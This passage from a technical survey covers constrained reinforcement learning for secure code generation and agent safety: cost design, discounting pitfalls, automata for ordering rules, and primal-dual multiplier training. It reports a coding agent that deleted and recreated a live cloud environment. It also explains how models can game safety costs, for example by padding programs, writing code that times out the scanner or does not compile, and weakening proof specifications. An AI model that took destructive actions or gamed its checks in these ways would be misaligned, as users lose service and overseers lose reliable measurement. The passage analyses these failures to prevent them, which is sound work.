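Ordinary PPO made the fine-tuned model slightly worse, while PPO with the token-level scheme made it better. In one task, the model had to read an array index from text and return −1 if the index was invalid, without terminating the program. After ordinary PPO, it checked the index but called `exit()` when the check failed, which would let an attacker shut the program down. After SRCode training, it returned −1 instead, a difference of only a few tokens inside one branch.

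Removing the scheme removes both its bonuses and the teacher's penalty for vulnerable programs, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of rewarding particular tokens. Some of the improvement may come from the extra security judgement rather than from which tokens are rewarded.

SRCode also adds its security terms to the reward without setting a limit on them, and their sum would make a poor cost for a CMDP. The bonus for each listed token and the maximum penalty are both 0.2. If that maximum applies to the whole program, as the formula suggests, a vulnerable program with ten listed tokens gains 2.0 and loses at most 0.2. A limit on the sum would therefore barely constrain how many programs are vulnerable. A designer could still use token-level signals to guide training, as long as the constraint uses the plain cost of the finished program.

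Credit assignment is easier between repair turns, because each turn produces a complete program that a checker can judge. Wang and colleagues score each turn on its own test results, so they do not divide the credit for one result among several turns. *MURPHY* (2025) instead extends GRPO with retrospective credit assignment, in which the results of later turns affect the credit for earlier ones.

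### How a discount can hide every vulnerability

A discount factor $\gamma$ scales a cost that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$. Much of CMDP theory uses discounting, and *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the discounted definition to text, with the next token as the action. A discount factor of 0.99 is common in robotics and games, but applying it to each token of a program can make a safety limit meaningless, because costs that arrive late in a long program count for almost nothing.

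Suppose a model writes programs of 500 tokens and every one of them is vulnerable. The cost of 1 arrives after the last token, so the expected discounted cost is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

If a designer set a limit of 0.15, meaning to allow 15 vulnerable programs in 100, this policy would satisfy it by a wide margin, and the constraint would not push training toward safer code. The limit has no effect for programs of 189 tokens or more, because $0.99^{189}$ is just under 0.15.

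Lowering the limit does not solve the problem, because the right value depends on the program's length. A limit of about 0.001 would allow less than 1% of 200-token programs to be vulnerable, 15% of 500-token programs, and again all 1,000-token programs. The model could also meet the limit by making programs longer, even just by adding comments, since every 69 extra tokens halve the discounted cost.

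Over a few repair turns, the same discount makes almost no difference. A cost on the fourth turn still counts at 0.97 of its full value. *Proof2Silicon* (Jha, Wan and Chen, 2025) trains a small model to improve the prompts given to a code-writing model. It uses a discount of 0.99 and at most seven rounds, so a result in the last round still counts at 0.94. *SafeCodeRL* (2026) trains a team of agents under a security constraint, with a discount of 0.99 and a limit of 0.15. Its actions are whole programs or edits, and it allows at most four rounds, so the discounting problem would arise only if someone applied those settings to individual tokens.

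Discounting rewards can be useful. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used a discount of 0.95 per token and found that removing it made the text less natural on a task based on film reviews. Tan encourages the model to succeed early by discounting success by a factor of 0.75 per repair attempt, so a proof found on the fourth attempt earns 0.42. But the same discount applied to a security cost would make vulnerabilities count less when the model delivers them late. If the model always delivered its program on the fourth attempt, a 5% limit on the discounted cost would allow almost 12% of the delivered programs to be vulnerable.

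The simple remedy is to set the cost discount to 1, whatever the reward discount is. Programs have a maximum length, so the undiscounted sum stays finite. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that virtually all implementations in its field use a discount of 1 for rewards.

### Actions that a later turn cannot undo

Jain and colleagues call multi-turn code writing "one-step recoverable" because the model can write the correct program on the next turn, whatever it has written so far. Correctness depends only on the problem and the new program, so a bad draft wastes at most one turn. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each of 50 turns. If each mistake spoils only its own turn, the model loses half a turn on average. If the first mistake also spoils every later turn, the average loss is about 11 turns.

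This property can simplify training. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) collected repair attempts from a reference model, cut them off at different turns and trained a model to write only the next program. This raised Qwen3 8B's score on the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark by 6.2 percentage points to 38.5%. The method did at least as well as two others that trained on complete multi-turn attempts, so ignoring the later turns did not seem to hurt.

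However, a model may fail to recover even when recovery is possible. In Tan's training logs, 558 attempts failed on the first turn, and only 14 of them later produced a program that the verifier accepted. In just over half, the model fell back on empty or nearly empty edits. A designer therefore cannot assume that a repair loop will remove vulnerabilities, and has to base the cost on a check of the final program.

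The same reasoning works for the security of text, since a secure `find_user` can replace a vulnerable one without leaving a trace. It fails when an agent acts on real files and services. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), each turn runs the agent's commands and adds the results to the history. The full state also includes the machine, which a command can change in ways that the history doesn't show. Tan recounts a case from late 2025 in which Amazon's Kiro coding agent had access to a live cloud environment and dealt with a routine problem by deleting and recreating the environment. This caused a 13-hour outage, and recreating the environment did not cancel the harm.

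When later steps may not undo an action's harm, its cost should be recorded when the agent acts and stay in the total whatever happens next. Suppose an agent posts a password on a public page and deletes the post a minute later. A check of the final state would find nothing wrong, but somebody may have copied the password. In the 207 incidents and exploits covered by *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, deletions made up 39% of the harmful operations and leaks of secrets another 17%.

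The designer still has to decide which actions incur a cost. Counting every change to a file would penalise ordinary editing. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions that let an agent edit local files and run tests freely, but require it to ask before deleting files, dropping database tables or overwriting shared code history. Actions in the second group could form a first list of those with a cost. Older work suggests a more general rule. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites research that penalised agents for making states unreachable, meaning that the agent could no longer return to them. But this rule would also penalise an agent for deleting a file at the user's request, so the cost has to depend on whether the user gave permission.

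Backups make it harder to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by the recovery available, and warns that restoring a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. It also distinguishes reversibility from severity and permission. For instance, a message to a colleague cannot be unsent even if it is harmless, and a reversible change to a payment system could do damage before anyone reverses it.

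The step responsible for a harmful action is easier to identify than the step responsible for a vulnerability, because the action log shows which step caused the harm. But discounting is again a problem in long sessions. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, a deletion on the 200th turn counts as 0.135, so an agent that wiped a folder on that turn in every session would still meet a limit of 0.15.

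## Turning test, scanner and proof results into costs

A checker returns a list of failed tests, a set of warnings or an unfinished proof, but a CMDP needs one number per attempt and a limit on its average. The designer has to choose how to convert the checker's output into that number, and each choice affects what a model can do without exceeding the limit.

### Reward or constraint

A result belongs in the reward if improving it is always better, and in a constraint if some level is good enough. Tests therefore normally supply the reward, and scanners supply the cost.

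If the aim is fast code, correctness can be the constraint. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) reports that rewarding speed more precisely produced faster programs but could make them less correct, especially where the tests covered little. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, by contrast, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combined correctness and speed in the reward and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score for fast code from 30.7% to 50.4% without lowering its score for correctness alone. A CMDP would instead reward speed, assign a cost of 1 to any program that fails a test, and limit the failure rate to, say, 20%. Only correct programs should earn the speed reward, since otherwise the model could earn it with programs that immediately return a wrong answer.

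Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried a similar arrangement on school maths problems. They rewarded short answers and used correctness and two format rules as constraints. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, using 257 tokens on average. GDPO, a method for training on several rewards at once, produced answers half as long, but only 76.8% were correct. However, a version of the constrained method that combined the scores before normalising them reached only 73.1%, so making correctness a constraint was not enough by itself.

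This arrangement doesn't reward correctness beyond what the limit requires. Under a 20% limit on failures, a model that fails on 10% of tasks can gain reward by letting more programs fail if the rest become faster. Girgis and colleagues use the threshold as a training target that stops the model from shortening its answers at the expense of correctness. They say they don't regard correctness above the threshold as worthless.

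### Indicator and graded costs

With an indicator cost, the limit is a rate between 0 and 1, so the designer can choose it without trial runs. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), a paper on video-game characters, recommends indicator costs for this reason. By contrast, it describes an earlier robotics study in which researchers first had to train without constraints to learn the range of their costs.

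A graded cost also reflects how serious the flaws are. *SafeCodeRL* assigns a cost of 0.2 to a low-severity flaw, 1.0 to a medium one and 2.0 to a high one, such as SQL injection. A program's cost is the sum over its flaws, capped at 3.0, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.15. If each attempt consists of one program and every flawed program has a single flaw of the same severity, the limit allows up to 75% of programs to be flawed when the flaws are low-severity, 15% when they are medium and 7.5% when they are high.

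| Flaws in each flawed program | Cost | Share of programs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| one low | 0.2 | 75% |
| one medium | 1.0 | 15% |
| one high | 2.0 | 7.5% |
| one high and one medium | 3.0 | 5% |
| five high | 3.0 (10.0 without the cap) | 5% (1.5% without the cap) |

A limit of 0.15 means "15% of programs" in only one row of the table. It allows a high-severity flaw in 7.5% of programs. The paper reports its results as the share of programs with at least one medium or high flaw, which can be anywhere from 0% to 15% when the average cost is 0.15. The formula also adds up costs over as many as four rounds of revision, so a high-severity flaw that survives all four costs almost 8, and the limit then allows it in only 1.9% of sessions.

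The scale also makes one high-severity flaw equivalent to two medium ones or ten low ones. A model can therefore add one SQL injection vulnerability and stay within the limit by removing ten hard-coded but harmless credentials. Moving security out of the reward means the designer doesn't have to decide how many passed tests offset one vulnerability, but a graded cost still requires deciding how many minor flaws equal a severe one.

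*SafeCodeRL* caps the cost because several findings in one batch could otherwise cause very large updates and destabilise PPO. But once a program reaches the cap, further flaws don't raise its cost. If a program has five SQL injections, repairing three leaves its cost at the cap of 3.0, and repairing a fourth lowers it to 2.0. A designer could instead limit the size of the update and leave the cost uncapped.

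An indicator has the same weakness once a program has one flaw, since a program with one vulnerability gets the same cost as one with ten. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) count the violations in each attempt because the count gives the learner more information than a yes or no. They also let the designer assign higher costs to severe violations.

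Using two indicators keeps some of the benefits of both approaches. The first could be 1 if the program has any high-severity flaw, with a limit of 1%, and the second could be 1 if it has any medium- or high-severity flaw, with a limit of 5%. Both limits are rates, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many medium flaws equal a high one. The model also gains something by reducing a flaw from high to medium.

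A program without flaws should have a cost of exactly zero on any scale, so that it cannot offset the cost of a flawed one. *SafeCodeRL* gives clean code a bonus of 1 in its reward. If the same bonus were subtracted from the cost, half the programs could contain SQL injection while the average cost stayed at zero.

### One limit or several

If all weaknesses share one limit, the model can meet it by removing only those that are easy to avoid. Under a 2% limit on programs with any vulnerability, it might eliminate path traversal but still produce SQL injection vulnerabilities in 2% of programs. Separate limits prevent this, and each gets its own multiplier. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model with separate 1% limits on causing collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. When the model got better at staying on the road but began to collide more often,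 the collision multiplier rose sharply. On a harder set of test scenes, the finished model still exceeded all three limits, leaving the drivable area in about 7% of the real scenes.

Separate limits on each weakness can together allow more vulnerable programs than the designer intended. If ten weaknesses each have a limit of 1%, up to 10% of programs can be vulnerable when no program has two of them. The designer can prevent this by adding a cost that equals 1 when a program has any vulnerability and 0 otherwise, with its own limit.

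Very narrow categories are also hard to measure during training. If a weakness occurred at exactly its limit of 0.1%, it would appear in about two programs in a batch of 2,048, the size NVIDIA used for Nemotron-Cascade 2. Roughly one batch in eight would contain none, so changes in the multiplier would depend largely on chance. Grouping related weaknesses, such as all kinds of injection, gives steadier estimates.

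Many limits at once can also stop the model from learning its task. Roy and colleagues trained a game character that could meet each of five behavioural limits when trained on one at a time. With all five, it met the limits but made no progress towards its goal. They solved this by adding a constraint that the character must reach its goal in 99% of attempts. A code model could fail in a similar way by writing nearly empty programs. The equivalent remedy would be a minimum test pass rate, provided that some policy can meet it alongside the security limits.

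Some rules flag code that the task requires, so working code cannot meet a low limit on violations. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, used the benchmark BaxBench, whose tasks require a web server to accept connections from outside its own machine. The analyser Semgrep has a rule against that setting. When the researchers showed models this warning, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. When Roy and colleagues deliberately set an impossible constraint, the multiplier kept growing until the character's performance collapsed. A designer should therefore compare each rule with the tasks before giving it a limit.

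### Choosing the limit

The limit should come from what users can accept, which is easiest to express with an indicator. *SafeCodeRL* instead justifies its limit of 0.15 by how it affects training. This limit leaves room for a small remaining cost while the model explores, but still raises the multiplier once violations become systematic. That doesn't explain why users would accept a high-severity flaw in 7.5% of programs.

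The designer should also measure the starting model's violation rate, because training can let it rise towards the limit. Girgis and colleagues set 1% limits on two kinds of violation in a simple grid game. With their preferred method, the multipliers adapted so that both rates rose towards the limit. If a code model starts with vulnerabilities in 2% of its programs, training it under a 5% limit could make it worse.

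Belzner and Wirsing require the limit to be met with a set level of confidence. Their procedure tests the finished policy repeatedly and updates an estimate of how likely the policy is to obey the rule. It stops once the results show, with the required confidence, whether the policy meets the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the policy's programs are vulnerable takes about 300 test programs if none of them is vulnerable, and about 470 if one is.

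### What each result can support

A limit applies to a checker's verdicts, which do not all give equally strong evidence about the program.

| Result | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| all tests pass | the results are right on the tested inputs | all other inputs |
| a test fails | the program is wrong on that input, if the test is right | how many other inputs fail |
| clean scan | the code matches none of the analyser's patterns | flaws that no pattern covers |
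| scanner warning | the code matches a pattern | whether an attacker could exploit it |
| completed proof | the specification holds for all inputs | anything the specification omits |
| failed proof | the verifier could not complete the proof | whether the program is wrong |

Security scanners can miss most insecure programs. Lunghi and colleagues ran two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with its own security tests. The scanners flagged only 3.5% of the programs, so the model would have met a 5% limit on flagged programs without any training. Yet 62% of the programs failed at least one security test. Many weaknesses in this benchmark have no recognisable code pattern, so it is a hard case for scanners. On the web applications of BaxBench, Semgrep flagged about a third of the same model's exploitable programs. Pattern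 rules also cannot find a missing permission check or a mistake in business logic.

A proof covers every input, but its value depends on the specification. Tan describes a Dafny task whose specification required only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returned 0 passed verification without solving the problem. The verifier also accepts a program if the model has weakened the specification or told the verifier to assume what it should prove. Tan therefore counts a proof as a success only if the original specification is intact and the program contains no such assumptions.

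A correct program can fail verification because it lacks the annotations that the verifier needs. Ma and colleagues added a second model that rewrote only the proof annotations in their code-writing model's output. This raised the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks with a verified program from 88.7% to 93.5%, which suggests that some of the programs that had failed were correct but had incomplete proofs. If every unverified program has a cost of 1, a 5% limit caps the share of unverified programs, and the share of wrong programs may be lower.

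### Timeouts, unknown verdicts and code that does not compile

Sometimes a checker cannot reach a verdict, because an analyser runs out of time or the automatic solver behind a verifier returns "unknown". Suppose a scanner flags 3 programs out of 100, clears 87 and times out on 10, and the limit is 5%. The violation rate is 3% if timeouts count as safe and 13% if they count as violations, so this choice determines whether the limit is met.

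Suppose ten of 100 programs time out. If each timeout is assigned a cost of 0, the measured rate is 3% and the model meets the limit. If each is assigned a cost of 1, the rate is 13% and the model exceeds the limit. Excluding the ten programs from the average gives a rate of 3.3%.

If a scanner timeout adds no cost, the model has a reason to write code that the scanner cannot finish analysing. Excluding timeouts from the average creates a similar incentive, because vulnerable programs that time out no longer count. In the extreme case, timeouts leave the checker with no effect. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested several analysers as guides during generation. With no analyser, 54.7% of programs were secure. Bandit and Semgrep each raised this to 62.7%, but CodeQL timed out and the share stayed at 54.7%.

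Assigning a cost to timeouts removes this incentive but also penalises safe programs that are hard to analyse. The model may then avoid long or complicated code even where the task needs it. A time limit in seconds can also give the same program different costs on a busy machine and an idle one. Limiting the solver's steps instead of its running time avoids this.

How to count a timeout depends on what the limit is meant to guarantee. If at least 95% of programs must have a proof, a timeout has to count as a violation, because it leaves the program without one. If at most 3% of programs may contain a known weakness, the designer can leave timeouts out of that cost and give them their own limit, perhaps 2%. At most 5% of programs would then be either flagged or undecided.

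Code that does not compile needs similar care, because a tool that cannot parse a program often reports no problems in it. A repair method that Lunghi and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B cut the share of flagged programs from 74.0% to 1.4%, but afterwards 52.0% of all programs were unflagged and broken, and only 46.6% were unflagged and working. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali, 2026) reports that 100% of the trained model's programs were clean under Bandit, but only 60% had valid syntax. If the 100% figure covers every program, 40% of the clean results came from code that Bandit could not parse.

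Ma and colleagues had the same problem with their reward, which counts the failures the verifier reports to measure how much of a proof is complete. A program that does not compile has no reported failures and would have scored a perfect 1, so they set its score to 0.

Code that does not compile earns no test reward and cannot be exploited, so counting it as a vulnerability would make the vulnerability limit harder to interpret. But if the multiplier on vulnerabilities grows large enough, the model does better by writing code that does not compile, just as it does better by writing nothing under a large fixed penalty. A separate limit on compilation failures prevents this and keeps the vulnerability rate easy to interpret. This limit can be strict because compilation errors, unlike many timeouts, are easy for the model to fix.

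### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules for agents concern a sequence of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that must confirm a user's identity before opening an order. Similarly, a coding agent might be forbidden to send anything over the network after reading a file of passwords. Each action is permitted on its own, so the cost of a network request depends on whether the agent has already read the file.

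Quint and colleagues turn such rules into costs in three steps. A translation function converts each action into one of a few symbols, here "reads secret", "uses network" or "other". A finite automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states, changes state as it receives the symbols. A cost function then assigns a number to each state. The automaton for the password rule looks like this:

| Current state | Agent reads secret | Agent uses network | Other action |
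|---|---|---|---|
| no secret read | go to "secret read" | stay | stay |
| secret read | stay | go to "violation" | stay |
| violation | stay | stay | stay |

If an agent runs the tests, reads the password file, edits a function and then sends a network request, the automaton reaches "violation" on the fourth action. If only entering that state incurs a cost of 1, the session's total cost is 1 if a violation occurred and 0 otherwise. If every turn in the state incurs a cost of 1, a violation on turn 10 of a 50-turn session gives a total of 41. To count each leak once, the designer can return the automaton to "secret read" after every violation.

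The automaton's state must also be part of the state the policy sees, because costs in a CMDP may depend only on the current state and action. A language model can often infer the automaton's state from the session's history, but earlier turns may be summarised or dropped in long sessions. A line in the prompt stating that the agent has read a secret would preserve this information. Quint and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots, using an automaton that tracked how close the robot was to a hazard. Giving the policy the automaton's state reduced violations in 9 of 12 tasks and increased the reward in 7.

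The agent incurs a cost only when it breaks the rule, which can make the rule slow to learn. Quint and colleagues therefore add a small extra cost when the automaton moves closer to a violation and subtract it when the automaton moves away. In the password example, reading the file would add this extra cost, although reading it is allowed. If the session ends without a network request, the designer has to subtract the extra cost at the end, or compare only the original cost with the limit. Otherwise the limit would also restrict permitted reading.

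These costs are only as reliable as the translation function, which may detect an agent reading the password file with a simple command but miss the same read through a script the agent has just written. A finite automaton also cannot remember an unlimited number of customers and orders. The full rule in Kamath and colleagues' example requires the order to belong to the person the agent has identified. They enforce it by checking the order's owner and blocking the call if the owner is someone else. To assign a cost to violations of this rule, the translation function would have to look up the owner and pass the automaton a symbol such as "own order" or "someone else's order".

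## Lagrange multipliers and primal-dual training

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to charge the model for exceeding the limit, and to adjust the charge during training until the cost settles at the limit. The charge per unit of cost is the multiplier, $\lambda$. With one limit, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Each additional limit adds a term with its own multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$.

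To see how this relates to the constrained problem, suppose an opponent picks the worst $\lambda$ for each policy. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower the Lagrangian without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the return $J_R$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the solution of the constrained problem. The dual problem reverses the order. It finds the best policy for each $\lambda$, and then the $\lambda$ with the lowest result:

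$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda), \qquad D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda)$$

$D(\lambda)$ is never below the best constrained return, because a feasible policy's Lagrangian is at least its return. The duality gap is $D^*$ minus the best constrained return.

In the two-style example, style A passes the tests 90% of the time and is vulnerable 30% of the time, style B passes 70% and is vulnerable 5%, and the limit is 10%. The dual function is

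$$D(\lambda) = \max\big(0.9 - 0.2\lambda,\;\; 0.7 + 0.05\lambda\big)$$

The first expression is for A and falls as $\lambda$ grows, while the second is for B and rises. They cross at $\lambda = 0.8$, where both equal 0.74. The best constrained policy, which uses A for one program in five, also earns 0.74, so the duality gap is zero.

The multiplier measures how much the reward would rise per unit increase in the limit. If the designer raised the limit from 10% to 11%, the model could use A for 24% of programs instead of 20%, and its reward would rise by 0.008, which is 0.8 extra passed programs for each extra vulnerable one.

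### The training loop

The slope of $D$ at a given $\lambda$ is $d - J_C(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy for that $\lambda$. Moving down the slope gives the update rule

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

with step size $\eta$. The multiplier rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The method is called dual ascent or dual descent, depending on the sign convention. For a code model, one round looks like this:

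1. Sample programs from the current model for a batch of prompts.
2. Run the tests and the scanner to get a reward $r$ and a cost $c$ for each program.
3. Score each program as $r - \lambda c$ and update the model's weights with PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm.
4. Compare the average cost of the batch with the limit $d$, and update $\lambda$.

Paternain and colleagues analyse a primal-dual method that trains the policy almost to its optimum before each change to $\lambda$. This takes a lot of compute for a language model, so primal-dual methods usually make only one or a few policy updates between changes.

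The $\max$ with zero keeps the multiplier $\lambda$ from going negative when the policy stays below the limit for a long time. A negative $\lambda$ would make training reward vulnerabilities.

Designers still have to choose the starting value of $\lambda$ and the step size. Results are sensitive to both, according to *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. If they are too large, the reward falls, and if they are too small, the policy may break the limit. The two-style example shows the second problem. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and the model always adopts the best style for the current $\lambda$, it uses A for the first 40 rounds with a step size of 0.1 and for the first 400 with a step size of 0.01.

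The same rule shows how long this early excess affects the average. As long as $\lambda$ starts at zero and never returns to it, $\lambda$ is just $\eta$ times the total excess so far. After $N$ rounds, the average excess over the limit is therefore

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) = \frac{\lambda_N}{\eta N}$$

With $\lambda$ near 0.8 and a step size of 0.1, the average vulnerability rate is 18% after 100 rounds and 10.8% after 1,000. If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over the limit shrinks towards zero, so primal-dual methods can meet the limit on average over a run.

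### Why the duality gap is zero

The constrained problem is not convex in the policy, so a zero gap needs a proof. Paternain and colleagues rely on three premises:

- Rewards and costs are bounded.
- At least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition).
- The learner can choose any policy that gives probabilities to actions in each state.

Let $P(d)$ be the best return under limit $d$. Because rewards and costs are bounded, the problem can be written in terms of occupancy measures. Every policy is allowed, so the learner can mix the best policies for two limits. The best return at the average of the two limits is therefore at least the average of the two best returns, so $P$ is concave.

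A concave function has a straight line that touches it at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let $\lambda$ be the slope of that line. For any policy,

$$J_R(\pi) \;\le\; P\big(J_C(\pi)\big) \;\le\; P(d) + \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi, \lambda) \le P(d)$ for every policy, so $D(\lambda)$ is at most $P(d)$. It also cannot be lower, so the two are equal. Slater's condition ensures that the line is not vertical, so its slope is finite and can serve as a multiplier. In the two-style example, $P$ rises in a straight line from 0.70 at a limit of 5% to 0.90 at 30%, so the slope is 0.8.

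### Three weak points

**Strict feasibility.** Text generation has a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, so the problem is a finite linear programme, and linear-programming theory gives a zero gap even without Slater's condition. What the condition adds is a bound on the multiplier. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, prove that the best multiplier is at most

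$$\frac{J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\bar\pi)}{\text{slack of } \bar\pi}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best constrained policy, $\bar\pi$ is any strictly feasible policy and its slack is the distance between its cost and the limit. With style B as $\bar\pi$, this gives $(0.74 - 0.70)/0.05 = 0.8$, exactly the right value. With the empty program, which earns nothing and has no vulnerabilities, it gives 7.4. A designer can use such a bound to cap the multiplier, but a cap that is too low disables the constraint. With a cap of 0.5, the model in the example would use A forever.

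**Limited policy classes.** If the model has to use one style for every program, the best return under a 10% limit is B's 0.70. The dual value is still 0.74, which leaves a duality gap of 0.04. A model that always takes the most probable token is limited in this way.

Neural networks are limited too, because the same weights have to serve every prompt and prefix. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a multiple of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how closely the network can match any desired policy in each state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They conclude that a rich enough network loses almost nothing, but acknowledge that many policy networks in use are not that flexible. For undiscounted text, the number of tokens replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an error of 0.01 per token over 500 tokens gives a bound of at least 5, which is useless for a reward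 between 0 and 1.

Their experiment used a small grid where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved for the best policy exactly at each multiplier, and shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step each time. The gap grew when they forced the agent to treat neighbouring squares as one, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned a successful policy.

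A designer may want the limit to hold even if the environment changes after training, for example because a tool returns different results. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the duality gap can then be positive. Its counterexample has two states. The agent earns reward in one and has to visit the other often enough. One action may take the agent to the second state, with a probability known only to lie within a range. The worst case for the reward is a high probability, while the worst case for the constraint is a low one.

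With a range of 25% to 75%, a discount of 0.5 and a required discounted visit total of 0.1, the best return is 1.727 and the dual value is 1.755. This gap depends on the policy choosing afresh in each state. If the agent tosses a coin at the start and then either always or never takes the uncertain action, it can reach 1.755. Such a coin toss helps in general, because a mixture's worst case is never worse than the average of the two policies' worst cases. A language model can condition on its own earlier tokens, so its first tokens can serve as the coin toss. The counterexample is therefore less of a problem for code models than for controllers without memory.

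### Why training oscillates

When the duality gap is zero, the dual problem has the same optimal value as the original problem, but solving it may not produce a policy that solves the original. The best multiplier, like the fixed weight of 0.8 earlier, does not single out the one-in-five mixture. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can fix the best multiplier and then treat the problem as an unconstrained one.

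Suppose that the model adopts the best style for the current $\lambda$ in each round and uses A when they tie. With a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by $0.1 \times (0.30 - 0.10) = 0.02$ after a round of A and falls by $0.1 \times (0.10 - 0.05) = 0.005$ after a round of B. Once $\lambda$ has reached 0.8, training repeats the same five rounds:

| Round | $\lambda$ at the start | Style | Vulnerable | $\lambda$ at the end |
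|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.800 | A | 30% | 0.820 |
| 42 | 0.820 | B | 5% | 0.815 |
| 43 | 0.815 | B | 5% | 0.810 |
| 44 | 0.810 | B | 5% | 0.805 |
| 45 | 0.805 | B | 5% | 0.800 |

The model uses only A in one of the five rounds and only B in the other four. Over all five, it averages a reward of 0.74 and a vulnerability rate of 10%. A smaller step size keeps $\lambda$ closer to 0.8, but the model still uses only A or only B in each round.

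A real model changes gradually, so it can pass through mixtures but tends to overshoot them. Suppose the share of A moves by small gradient steps, and each round updates both the share and the multiplier from their old values. Near the solution, the two values then circle it. The multiplier keeps rising while the share of A is too high, so by the time the share has fallen to 20%, the multiplier is far above 0.8 and still pushes the share down. With a step size of 0.1 for both, a full circle takes about 250 rounds and ends about 8% further from the solution than it began.

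*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) generalizes this calculation to problems that are linear in both the policy and the multiplier. For these problems, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from the solution by a factor greater than 1, however small the step.

Slow learning also makes the swings larger. In the monitoring task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, one multiplier passed the switching point at about round 382,000, but the policy had to relearn its behaviour and switched only at about round 390,000. The multiplier kept growing meanwhile, so the agent broke its requirement for longer.

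### Averaging, and multipliers as an input

One remedy is to deploy a mixture of the policies from the whole run, choosing among the saved policies at random. Most older convergence proofs cover this mixture, but their guarantee applies only to the mixture as a whole. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that any one of those policies may badly violate the limit.

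Although training stores every policy, the best mixture needs at most two of them when there is one limit, and at most $K + 1$ when there are $K$ limits. This follows from the linear programme that chooses the mixing weights. In the example, a team could keep one checkpoint that writes in style A and one in style B, and send a fifth of requests to the first. It would need accurate measurements of both checkpoints, and the code returned for that fifth of requests would still have a 30% vulnerability rate.

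Averaging the checkpoints' token probabilities is not a substitute, as the two string-building policies showed. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) averages occupancy measures instead, but its method requires a table with an entry for every state-action pair, which is impossible for text.

Another remedy is to give the policy the current multiplier $\lambda$ as an input and adjust $\lambda$ during use. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train this policy on randomly chosen values of $\lambda$, with the reward that each value implies, and apply the update rule only after training. A code model could read $\lambda$ from a line in its prompt. In the two-style example, it would learn to use A when $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and B when it is above, and the service would then repeat the cycle of one A and four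 Bs while it ran.

The costs of such a run provably meet the limits in the long term with probability one. The average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the largest possible distance between a cost and its limit. For an indicator cost with a 10% limit, $B$ is 0.9, so a step size of 0.1 gives a maximum loss of about 0.04. In a larger monitoring task with four regions, all 100 test runs met the requirements. For a code service, the limit would hold over the whole stream of requests, but a user whose request arrived in an A round would not benefit from the B rounds around it.

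### PID control and optimistic updates

Other remedies try to damp the oscillation, which averages and extra inputs leave in place, so that the final policy, or "last iterate", is itself close to the solution.

PID control is a standard engineering method for keeping a measured quantity at a target, as a thermostat does. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. With $e_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess, the multiplier becomes

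$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_P\, e_k + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big)$$

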